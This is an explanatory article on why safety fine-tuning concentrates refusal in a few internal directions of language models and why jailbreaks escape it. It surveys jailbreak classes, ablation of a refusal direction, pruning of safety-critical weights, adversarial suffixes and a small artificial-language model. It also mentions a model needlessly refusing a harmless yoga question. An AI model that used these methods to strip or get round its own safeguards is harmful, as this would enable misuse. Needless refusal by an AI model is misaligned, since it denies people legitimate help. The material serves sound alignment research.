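# How safety fine-tuning concentrates refusal in a few internal directions, and why harmful prompts that resemble safe data escape it

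## Background: safety fine-tuning, activations and subspaces

Safety fine-tuning is extra training that makes a large language model refuse harmful requests while still following safe ones. Developers usually apply it last, after a model has learned to follow instructions, and it is one of the main safeguards against people using a capable model for fraud or violence. People have still found jailbreaks for many safety-tuned models. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

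In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) sought to explain why safety fine-tuned models refuse some harmful prompts but answer others. They studied how safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their geometric explanation concerns which directions a weight matrix responds to and which it can produce, so understanding it requires some knowledge of how developers train these models and a little linear algebra.

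### Three stages of training

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and gains most of its abilities. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. The instruction-tuned model will attempt almost any task it can do, including harmful ones, because its training hasn't distinguished harmful tasks from others.

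Safety fine-tuning trains the model to respond differently to harmful and safe prompts. People rank several of the instruction-tuned model's outputs for the same prompt by safety, which yields a preferred answer and a less preferred one. For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer is a refusal. The training data also include safe prompts, for which the preferred answer is helpful. Without them, a model could do perfectly by refusing everything.

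The training stages can be hard to tell apart from outside a company. Meta released pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2, but never the instruction-tuned version in between. Jain and colleagues therefore had to compare the chat version with the pretrained one, which mixes the effects of instruction tuning and safety fine-tuning.

### Three ways to train refusal

Jain and colleagues studied three safety fine-tuning methods, all of which use the loss ℓ(y) of an answer y. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y after the prompt. An answer with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. We write y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the less preferred one.

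Supervised safety fine-tuning uses only the preferred answers and makes each of them more probable:

minimize the average of ℓ(y⁺)

The model sees refusals to imitate, and no examples of what to avoid.

Unlearning adds the missing half. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and at the same time lowers that of the less preferred one:

minimize the average of ℓ(y⁺) − γ ℓ(y⁻)

The number γ sets the weight of the second term. Developers first used unlearning mainly for privacy, to make a model forget particular data. Jain and colleagues took their loss from the survey *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), which also treats unlearning as a safety tool.

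Training can also drop the first term, the one for good answers, and only make harmful answers less likely. This is gradient ascent. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) argues for it on the grounds that developers need no examples of good answers and that a very large model should have enough spare capacity to withstand it. But in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), gradient ascent on harmful responses substantially reduced accuracy on HellaSwag and MMLU, two standard tests of general ability. The formula gives a reason to expect such damage. As the probability of a harmful answer approaches zero, its loss grows without limit, so training can always improve its objective by distorting the model further. The term for good answers counteracts this distortion.

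Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the third method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict human preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO skips the reward model and learns directly from the pairs. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference, and asks how much more probable each answer has become since training began. With p for the probability under the model in training and p₀ for the probability under the reference:

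minimize the average of −log σ( β log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − β log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. At the start p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times more probable and the harmful answer ten times less probable, then with β at 0.1 the bracket becomes 0.46 and the loss falls to about 0.49. As training raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer, the pair has less effect on the weights. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this tapering could make the model degenerate.

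Jain and colleagues changed the formula slightly, putting β on the preferred answer and a separate, smaller γ on the less preferred one. In their experiments β was 0.1 and γ was 0.01 or 0.002, so the pull towards the preferred answer was weighted ten or fifty times as heavily as the push away from the other. Their unlearning runs had a similar imbalance, with γ at 0.1 or 0.01 against a weight of 1. As they ran them, both methods mostly trained the model to give the preferred answer and only lightly penalized the alternative.

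### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then revises that vector layer by layer. The vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularized a useful way of seeing the process. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result back. At any depth, the stream is just the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added. One block of the network performs two such additions:

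x → x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x → x + MLP(x)

Attention moves information from one token to another, so the vector of a prompt's last token can carry information about the whole request. The MLP layer works on each token separately. After the last block, a final matrix converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Most of what Jain and colleagues measured happens in the MLP layer, which consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

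MLP(x) = W̄ φ(Wx)

The first matrix, W, expands the vector. The function φ passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens negative ones towards zero, and the second matrix, W̄, shrinks the result to its old size so that it can join the stream. In the small model that Jain and colleagues trained, W takes 192 numbers to 768 and W̄ takes them back to 192. The fourfold expansion is typical, according to Elhage and colleagues, though the sizes in commercial models are far larger, with streams that can run into the tens of thousands of numbers. (Jain and colleagues count W and W̄ as two MLP layers. The more common usage, which Elhage and colleagues follow, gives that name to the pair.)

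Researchers talk about directions in the residual stream because its individual coordinates have no special status. Layers read from the stream and add to it by matrix multiplication, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix to match, and leave the model's behavior unchanged. If the stream contains a signal for some concept, there is no reason to expect it to lie along a single coordinate.

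### A concept as a direction

A direction is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations. An activation's projection on a direction is the dot product of the two. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions, so the projection measures how strongly a concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation would have large projections on the directions for "tallness", "peak" and "pyramid". One activation can carry many concepts, provided that their directions are distinct enough for later layers to tell them apart.

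Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) define a feature's direction more exactly in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. A direction belongs to a feature, such as refusing, if there are two inputs where the second's activation equals the first's plus a positive multiple of that direction, and the feature is more probable for the second. Unlike a mere correlation, this definition ties the direction to what the model does.

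To estimate such a direction, researchers mostly use a difference of averages. They run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the activations of each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

r = (average harmful activation) − (average harmless activation)

Dividing r by its length gives the direction. In a made-up example with two-number activations, harmful prompts produce (4, 5) and (6, 5), which average (5, 5), and harmless prompts produce (1, 1) and (3, 1), which average (2, 1). The difference between the averages, r, is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average projects to 7 on this direction and the harmless average to 2. A new prompt with activation (4, 3) projects to 4.8, slightly closer to the harmful average.

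In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and subtracted one average from the other to find the refusal direction, whose strength tracks whether a model is about to refuse. They took activations at the tokens that follow the user's instruction, when the model has the whole request available but has not begun to reply. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they tested the candidates to find the one with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on everything else. The method has hardly changed since. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies it with 450 prompts of each kind, and Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, defines the refusal direction by the same subtraction.

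Subtracting averages cancels what the two sets of prompts have in common and keeps every average difference between them, which may include more than harm. If the harmful prompts are also shorter, or more often about chemistry, the result will contain some of that too. Pan and colleagues object to single directions because a direction computed from two contrasting sets adds up all the signals that separate them, and can hide that there were several.

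*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the hypothesis, as usually worded, may be too loose to test. According to the survey, a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, a particular place in that model, a stated definition of the feature and a given dataset, so "the harmfulness direction of Llama-3" is an incomplete description. This matters for research on refusal because Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from the residual stream, while Jain and colleagues took many of theirs from inside the MLP layer, after the expansion, where vectors have a different number of dimensions.

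### What a matrix can respond to and what it can produce

A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. In three-dimensional space, two different directions give a plane. Strang's textbook, which Jain and colleagues cite on this topic, uses the example of the plane formed by all combinations of the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6).

Every weight matrix has subspaces of this kind on its input side and on its output side, and singular value decomposition (SVD) finds them. It rewrites the action of a matrix W on an input x as a sum of simple steps:

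Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each step measures how much of x lies along an input direction v, multiplies that amount by a number σ, and produces an output along a direction u. The v's are mutually perpendicular, and so are the u's. The σ's are called singular values and are conventionally ordered from largest to smallest. A large σ means the matrix strongly amplifies the part of x along the corresponding v.

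The v's with non-zero σ span the row space of W, which contains the input directions that affect W's output. An input perpendicular to the row space produces zero. The matching u's span the column space, which contains the outputs that W can produce. The left null space contains the output directions perpendicular to the column space, and W cannot produce these from any input. Jain and colleagues write "null space" in their abstract, but their measurements of weights concern the left null space.

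For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) takes an input (a, b) to the output (a, b, 0). Its row space is the entire plane of inputs, because every non-zero input gives a non-zero output. Its column space is the plane of the first two output axes. Its left null space is the third output axis, because the last number of the output is always zero.

Suppose further training adds a second matrix of the same shape to this one, with a 2 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. The input (1, 0) still gives (1, 0, 0), but (0, 1) now gives (0, 1, 2) instead of (0, 1, 0). The original matrix could not produce (0, 1, 2) from any input. The added matrix has a one-dimensional row space, the second input axis, so it barely changes the output for an input with a small component along that axis. For example, (1, 0.1) now gives (1, 0.1, 0.2) instead of (1, 0.1, 0).

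The first MLP matrix in Jain and colleagues' small model has the same tall shape. It maps 192 numbers to 768, so its column space has at most 192 dimensions. Its left null space, which the matrix's outputs cannot reach, has at least 576. A random direction in the 768-dimensional space would therefore have, on average, at least three quarters of its squared length in the left null space. A weight change that lies mostly there is notable only if its share in the left null space is larger than ordinary training would produce.

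Singular values in a trained network are rarely exactly zero, though many are small. Researchers therefore have to choose a cutoff below which they treat them as zero, so a direction that a matrix "cannot produce" may be one it hardly produces. The number of directions they count depends on this cutoff.

### Counting directions

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. It is nearly useless for trained weights because a tiny change to them can raise it to the maximum. Researchers studying refusal commonly use two substitutes, which can give very different values for the same matrix.

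The effective rank of a matrix is the number of directions needed to account for a chosen share of the sum of its squared singular values. Jain and colleagues set the share at 99% and call the result the empirical rank. Pan and colleagues use the same formula with several different shares.

Stable rank is that same total divided by the square of the largest singular value:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

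The stable rank requires no threshold and does not have to be a whole number. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, show that for any non-zero matrix it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. When it is close to 1, one direction dominates. They also point out that some authors call the stable rank "effective rank", so an "effective rank" reported in a paper may be the stable rank or a different quantity.

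Suppose a matrix has singular values 3, 1 and 1. Their squares are 9, 1 and 1, which sum to 11. The stable rank is 11/9, or about 1.2, which suggests that the matrix has essentially one direction. The first direction accounts for 9/11 of the total, about 82%, and the first two for 10/11, about 91%. Reaching 99% takes all three, so the effective rank at that threshold is 3, while at 80% it would be 1.

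The gap between stable rank and effective rank can be much wider in larger matrices. If a matrix has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, the squares sum to 200 and the largest square is 100, so the stable rank is 2. Yet reaching 99% of the total takes 99 directions. Stable rank mostly measures how far the strongest direction stands out, while effective rank at a high threshold depends on the many weak ones. Whether safety training uses "a few" directions can therefore depend on which measure a researcher reports.

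Stable rank can rise when a matrix loses a direction, as an example from Ipsen and Saibaba shows. The 3-by-3 diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 3 again has singular values 3, 1 and 1, so its stable rank is 11/9. Deleting the last column leaves the 3-by-2 matrix worked through above, whose stable rank is 2 because the dominant direction is gone. A rise in stable rank can therefore come from a weaker leading direction, without any new directions.

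Researchers also measure different matrices, and finding few important directions in one does not guarantee finding few in the others. Jain and colleagues apply SVD to weights and to changes in weights. Pan and colleagues fit a linear map to how activations shift during safety fine-tuning, then decompose that map. Labunets subtracts the average harmless activation from each harmful prompt's activation and stacks the results into a matrix, with one row per prompt.

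### The central claim

According to Jain and colleagues, safety fine-tuning makes a small change to a model's weights, and the change responds mainly to a few directions that are strong in the activations of harmful requests. It moves these activations away from those of safe requests, and the model refuses. A successful jailbreak produces activations close to those of safe requests, so the change has little effect and the model answers.

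## First explanations of why refusals fail, 2023 to mid-2024

Before Jain and colleagues published their study in July 2024, some researchers were sorting the prompts that got past safety training to find what they had in common. Others were looking inside models for what the training had changed. The two groups rarely connected their results. The models they studied are now several generations old, and later studies have corrected some of their findings, but researchers still use much of their vocabulary and many of their methods.

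### What successful jailbreaks have in common

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak that exploits this conflict combines a harmful request with a legitimate one that makes the model more likely to comply. Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal how films end. A user asks for an ending and adds an ordinary style instruction that is hard to follow while refusing. To refuse, the model would have to disobey a harmless instruction, and its training penalized that. Once the reply has opened in the requested style, a refusal is also unlikely because replies that begin helpfully seldom turn into refusals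 in the model's training text.

In mismatched generalization, a harmful request takes a form that the model understands but safety training did not cover. Pretraining data is far larger and far more varied than safety training data, so the model learns many abilities that the refusal examples don't cover. If the developer in the film example wrote all the refusal examples in English, a user might get the ending by asking in Welsh.

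Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and labeled the replies by hand. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. At least one jailbreak worked for every request on every model. They then tried the three best methods on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

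Controlled variations gave better evidence of why the attacks worked than success rates alone. One competing-objectives attack worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the researchers replaced the part meant to work against refusal with something neutral. Another attack's success rate fell from 25% to zero when they reversed its instructions. To test mismatched generalization, they put the requests into a text encoding and compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with the stronger GPT-4. In this test, the weakness appeared only in the model that could read the encoding. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests, while 91% of the replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read them, were too confused to classify.

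Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model resisted every role-play attack. It even refused a harmless request in the same format. Attacks in other forms still worked, so the training had not carried over to them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because safety training must also cover each new ability.

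The two classes describe how people construct attacks, and they overlap. The strongest attack on GPT-4 combined both and worked on 94% of the 32 requests. The researchers, who had no access to the weights of these commercial models, described their evidence as indirect and suggested that others look for the mechanism inside the models.

Researchers still use both classes, for instance in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), but the success rates from 2023 are out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) still describes universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system the institute tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) found no universal jailbreak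 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. With the same tools, finding one for Grok 4.5 or for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Developers now add filters and monitors to their models, so these figures do not show how much refusal training itself has improved.

### Small changes to the weights

The first studies of fine-tuned weights suggested that safety training leaves dangerous abilities in place. Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely alters what a model can do. It usually adds a minimal "wrapper", and a few steps of further training on a related task can bring the hidden ability back. They warned that a developer could remove a safety wrapper by accident.

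Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such a hidden ability after DPO in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They studied toxic language, such as insults and obscenities. They treated an MLP layer's output as a sum of fixed vectors, the columns of the layer's second matrix, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Each vector and its multiplier make up a neuron. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on about 560,000 labeled online comments to find a direction for toxicity, then picked the 128 neurons whose vectors lay closest to it.

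Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between every parameter before and after training (1 means two vectors point the same way). The toxic neurons kept the same vectors but were less active, because tiny changes across many neurons in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the region that triggers them. When Lee and colleagues made seven of these neurons easier to trigger, the toxicity score rose again to 0.458.

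This was strong evidence that DPO can suppress a behavior without removing the ability behind it, at least in one small model. It was weaker evidence about refusal, because GPT-2 had learned to write milder text, not to decline requests. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Lee co-wrote, confirmed that DPO barely changes the weights but found that quieter toxic neurons do not explain most of its effect. The team studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each model as it was before DPO, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in the others. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, about half of which pushed towards toxicity and half away from it, with a net reduction.

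Boyi Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of a model that matter for refusal and little else, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama-2. They scored every weight twice, by its importance when the model refuses harmful requests and by its importance when it follows ordinary instructions. They kept the weights that scored high for refusal but not for ordinary instructions. They made a similar selection among the ranks of each weight matrix, which are the simple one-direction pieces that add up to the matrix.

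The parts they isolated made up about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from zero to over 90%, while its average accuracy on six standard tests, originally 0.58, stayed above 0.5. In one configuration, removing six safety ranks per matrix raised the share to 71% with no loss of accuracy. These shares count any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, even if the reply is useless.

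How the weights were selected mattered a great deal. When Boyi Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for refusal, accuracy fell to about 0.35, evidently because those weights were also used for other tasks. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose to 94%, and freezing the safety-critical weights lowered it only to 89% at best. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning had created new routes around the original refusal mechanism.

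Later work casts doubt on whether there is one fixed set of safety weights. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the weight scoring on four models with ten different sets of harmful requests. They divided the number of weights selected in all ten runs by the number selected in at least one. The result ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 depending on the model and settings, and from 0.15 to 0.37 once they excluded weights that also matter for ordinary instructions. Ten unrelated selections would share almost no weights, so the scoring does detect something the sets have in common. But the 3% figure comes from one method and one set of prompts, and a different set would have selected partly different weights.

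### The first words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, also argued that safety training changes little, but they measured the change in a model's output. Llama-2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time. That rate fell to between 2% and 16% when the researchers started its replies with the opening words of a refusal, depending on which words they used. A model can therefore look safe if training changes only how it opens a reply.

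Qi and colleagues checked whether real models rely on this shortcut by running chat models and their pretrained versions over the same harmful answers and comparing the probabilities they gave to each token. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, probably because people who write example refusals for training hardly ever start with a harmful answer and then break off. When Qi and colleagues added examples like this to the training data, the model often became more robust to attacks that work by changing how the reply begins.

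Their explanation accounts well for competing-objectives attacks, since many of them affect the opening of the reply. But it starts from the model's output and doesn't explain how the model produces a refusal.

### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues looked for that choice in the residual stream. They computed a candidate refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, then tested whether it caused refusals or merely accompanied them. They tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The developers of Gemma and Llama had used preference optimization, and those of Qwen and Yi had used other fine-tuning, so the result did not depend on one training method.

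When Arditi and colleagues prevented a model from representing the direction, it largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction to the model's activations on harmless requests, the model refused them. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble topics that models refuse to discuss.

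In some models, the refusal direction did not fully control refusal. Llama-2's default system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, contains explicit safety guidelines. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 test requests without this prompt, but to only 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. Llama-2 may therefore have had another way to produce a safe reply.

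Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof that each model has at least one direction that can switch refusal on and off. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later reported several. The experiments by Arditi and colleagues also didn't settle what the direction represents. It might represent refusal, or something like "harm" or "danger" that leads to refusal.

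### From the weights to the prompts that defeat them

None of this work showed how a harmful prompt gets past the small change that safety training makes. Lee and colleagues offered their finding as an explanation of jailbreaks, but they brought toxicity back by altering the model and tested no jailbreak prompts. Boyi Wei and colleagues did use attack prompts, and found that these succeeded once under 1% of the weights were removed, less than plain requests required, but they did not trace what such prompts do inside an intact model.

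Arditi and colleagues came closest to explaining why refusals fail. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B Chat normally refuses and added an adversarial suffix, a string of text that a computer search has tuned to prevent refusal. The refusal signal at the last token dropped to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The attention components that contribute most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix. The experiment tested only one suffix on one small model, and it did not connect this drop to the weights that safety training had changed. The result also seemed to conflict with an earlier study, in which adversarial suffixes left a model's representation of harmfulness largely intact.

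Jain and colleagues gave this missing connection as the reason for their study. They trained a small model on artificial data, which let them compare its weights before and after safety fine-tuning and construct examples of both classes of jailbreak.

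## A small model built to study safety fine-tuning, 2024

Outsiders rarely know which harmful requests a company used in safety training. When a jailbreak works on a commercial model, they can guess that training never covered its form, but they can't check. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a small artificial language and training a model on it from scratch. This let them decide which inputs counted as unsafe and keep some forms of input out of safety training. In their conference slides, they describe this setup as a way to generate plausible hypotheses, some of which they then checked on Llama models.

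Researchers still trade scale for control. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of how unsafe behavior spreads through fine-tuning, uses artificial tasks to control the pretraining data of a model the size of GPT-2 small. The researchers could not run comparable pretraining experiments on models as large as modern instruction-tuned ones.

### Operators and operands

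Many ordinary instructions contain an operator, the thing to do, and an operand, the thing to do it to. Whether an instruction is harmful can depend on both. In an example from Jain and colleagues, designing a bomb is unsafe but designing a cycle is safe. Asking for the history of bombs is also safe. A model that refused every request containing "bomb" or every request containing "design" would therefore refuse some safe requests.

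In the artificial language, an operator is a single token and an operand is a text of 15 to 25 tokens. Every input contains two operators and one operand, and the model has to apply the operators one after the other and output the result. Jain and colleagues used two operators so they could later imitate jailbreaks that combine a safe task with an unsafe one.

Each operator is a one-to-one mapping from the vocabulary to itself. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, p, q and r. One operator turns p into q, q into r and r into p. Another swaps p and q and leaves r unchanged. Given the text "p r q", the first operator produces "q p r", and the second turns that into "p q r", which is the correct output. Every instruction therefore has exactly one correct output, the same length as its text, and a program can grade the model's answer token by token.

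The texts come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols. A program starts with one symbol, picks one of the rules for replacing it with equal probability, and repeats this for each new symbol until only words are left. In a grammar of English, "sentence" might become "noun phrase" and "verb phrase", and "noun phrase" might then become "the" and "noun". In this study, the replacements form a tree with six levels and the finished text at its tips.

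Jain and colleagues divided the symbols at the third level into two groups. Safety fine-tuning uses ten operators. Eight are safe and two are unsafe when the text is generated from the first group, and these numbers are reversed for the second group. The researchers chose the third level because a split at the second would have involved fewer symbols and made the task easier, while a split further down would have made the texts too short.

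Two operators are unsafe with both kinds of text and another two are safe with both, so the operator alone determines whether a prompt containing one of these four is safe. The model has to combine operator and text only for the remaining six. Jain and colleagues set it up this way because they wanted some operators to behave like "destroy", which appears in harmful requests more often than "design" does.

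A model could also have learned a shortcut by memorizing what each operator does to each token and ignoring the rest of the text. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues used four grammars in the early training. The grammars have different but partly overlapping sets of final tokens, and the same operator performs a different mapping in each grammar, so the model has to use the surrounding text to determine which mapping applies. For safety fine-tuning, they used only one grammar to keep the task simple.

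The model refuses an unsafe input by outputting the same null token at every position of the answer. Jain and colleagues chose this design because chat models' refusals vary little, and many begin with some version of "I can't".

### The model and its training

The model is a minGPT, a compact open-source version of the GPT design. It has about three million parameters, compared with seven billion in the smallest Llama-2. Each of its six blocks contains six attention heads and an MLP layer that expands the residual stream from 192 numbers to 768 and shrinks it back. These dimensions put about 1.8 million of the parameters in the MLP matrices, which are the largest part of the network and the part that Jain and colleagues examined most closely.

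Pretraining and instruction tuning ran together for 100,000 steps, which took more than eight hours on one graphics card. At first the model trained mostly on predicting the texts, which taught it the grammars. Jain and colleagues gradually shifted the balance towards predicting the outputs, which taught it the operators. They found that the gradual shift made training more stable. Their "instruction-tuned model" is the model at the end of this combined run.

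Safety fine-tuning took another 10,000 steps. For a safe input, the preferred answer was the correct output and the less preferred one was a string of null tokens. For an unsafe input, the two were swapped. DPO and unlearning therefore penalized both needless refusals and harmful answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred answers, so it penalized neither directly.

They ran each of the three methods at two learning rates, which gave six safety-tuned models. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The medium rate started at 0.0001, a tenth of the peak rate in the earlier training, and the small one at 0.00001. For some comparisons they also fine-tuned a baseline model to follow instructions in the usual way, without null tokens, to see how much of the change in the weights comes from fine-tuning in general.

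On ordinary tests with 1,000 new inputs of each type, all six models produced at least 98.6% of the correct tokens on safe inputs and at least 99.6% of the null tokens on unsafe ones. But Jain and colleagues also measured how often the models produced the forbidden output on unsafe inputs. This ranged from 5% for unlearning at the medium rate to 72.8% for supervised fine-tuning at the small rate.

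A model can't output a null token and a different token in the same position, so the two sets of figures must come from different test conditions. The forbidden-output test probably gave the model the correct earlier tokens before each prediction, in which case it measured whether the model would continue a reply that had already begun to comply. Jain and colleagues also report jailbreak success as the accuracy of the forbidden output. Those success rates should therefore be compared with the rate for plain unsafe inputs, which is far above zero for supervised fine-tuning.

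### Artificial jailbreaks

Jain and colleagues built counterparts of both classes of jailbreak, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They illustrated each class with an example that worked on Llama-2 70B Chat.

The researchers imitated competing objectives by mixing safe and unsafe material, either in the operators or in the text. A mixed-operator input pairs an operator that is safe for its text with one that is unsafe for it. In a mixed-text input, the text is generated from a symbol above the third level of the tree, so it can contain material from both groups. Its operators are safe with one group and unsafe with the other.

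To simulate mismatched generalization, the researchers left two additional operators out of safety fine-tuning. The model had already learned both, and each performs exactly the same mapping as one of the ten operators described above. An attack input uses one of these two operators. It resembles a harmful request in a language absent from the refusal examples, because the model can interpret the request but has never learned to refuse it in that form.

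They also tried an optimized-input attack. They added up to ten extra vectors to the input and used the model's weights to adjust those vectors so that the model would be more likely to comply.

The two classes are harder to separate in this language than their names suggest. Safety fine-tuning includes only inputs whose two operators are both safe or both unsafe for the text. If an operator can appear twice, there are 100 possible ordered pairs. For text from the mostly safe group, 64 are safe, 4 are unsafe and 32 are mixed. Safety fine-tuning leaves out the mixed pairs, which are the ones the mixed-operator attack uses. It also leaves out the mixed texts. When a mixed input succeeds, the cause could be a conflict between two learned objectives or a gap in the training examples, and the experiment doesn't show which. The training also never labeled mixed inputs. Jain and colleagues count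 an answer to one as a failure by analogy with real requests, where a harmless addition doesn't make a harmful answer acceptable.

### Checks on Llama

For the full-size models, Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 prompts by hand, used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones, and took 100 of these for evaluation. Each prompt combines an operator with an operand, as in the artificial language. In the printed samples, "design" appears with both "cycle" and "bomb", but the other safe operators are "write", "help", "teach" and "compose", and the other unsafe ones are "hijack", "steal", "injure" and "poison". A model could sort nearly all of these samples by the verb alone. The prompts can test whether a chat model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but they only weakly test whether it does so by combining operator and operand.

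The Llama experiments covered only some of the measurements made on the small model:

| Measurement | Small model | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of safe and unsafe activations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output directions of the weight change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inputs to which the weight change responds | Yes | No | No |
| Shift in activations after fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No |
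| Effect of scaling the weight change up or down | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity to small changes in the input | Yes | No | No |
| Activations of jailbreaks | Yes | No | No |

This study's evidence about which inputs trigger the weight change, and about the activations jailbreaks produce, comes only from the three-million-parameter model. These are the two most important gaps, because the explanation of why attacks succeed depends on both.

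Even the measurements on Llama's weights are hard to interpret. There was no instruction-tuned Llama-2 to compare with, so the "weight change" is the whole difference between the base and chat models. Meta may not have been able to make a cleaner comparison either. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe a supervised stage that mixed safety examples with general ones. The two examples they print are a poem about the periodic table and a refusal to insult the user. Several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback followed, for helpfulness as well as safety.

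Researchers now have better models for studying safety fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025) released the checkpoints and training data from every stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses Olmo 3, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, which all have separate checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. But these stages differ by training method, so comparing them isolates safety training only if the developers kept the safety examples to one stage.

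### What the artificial language leaves out

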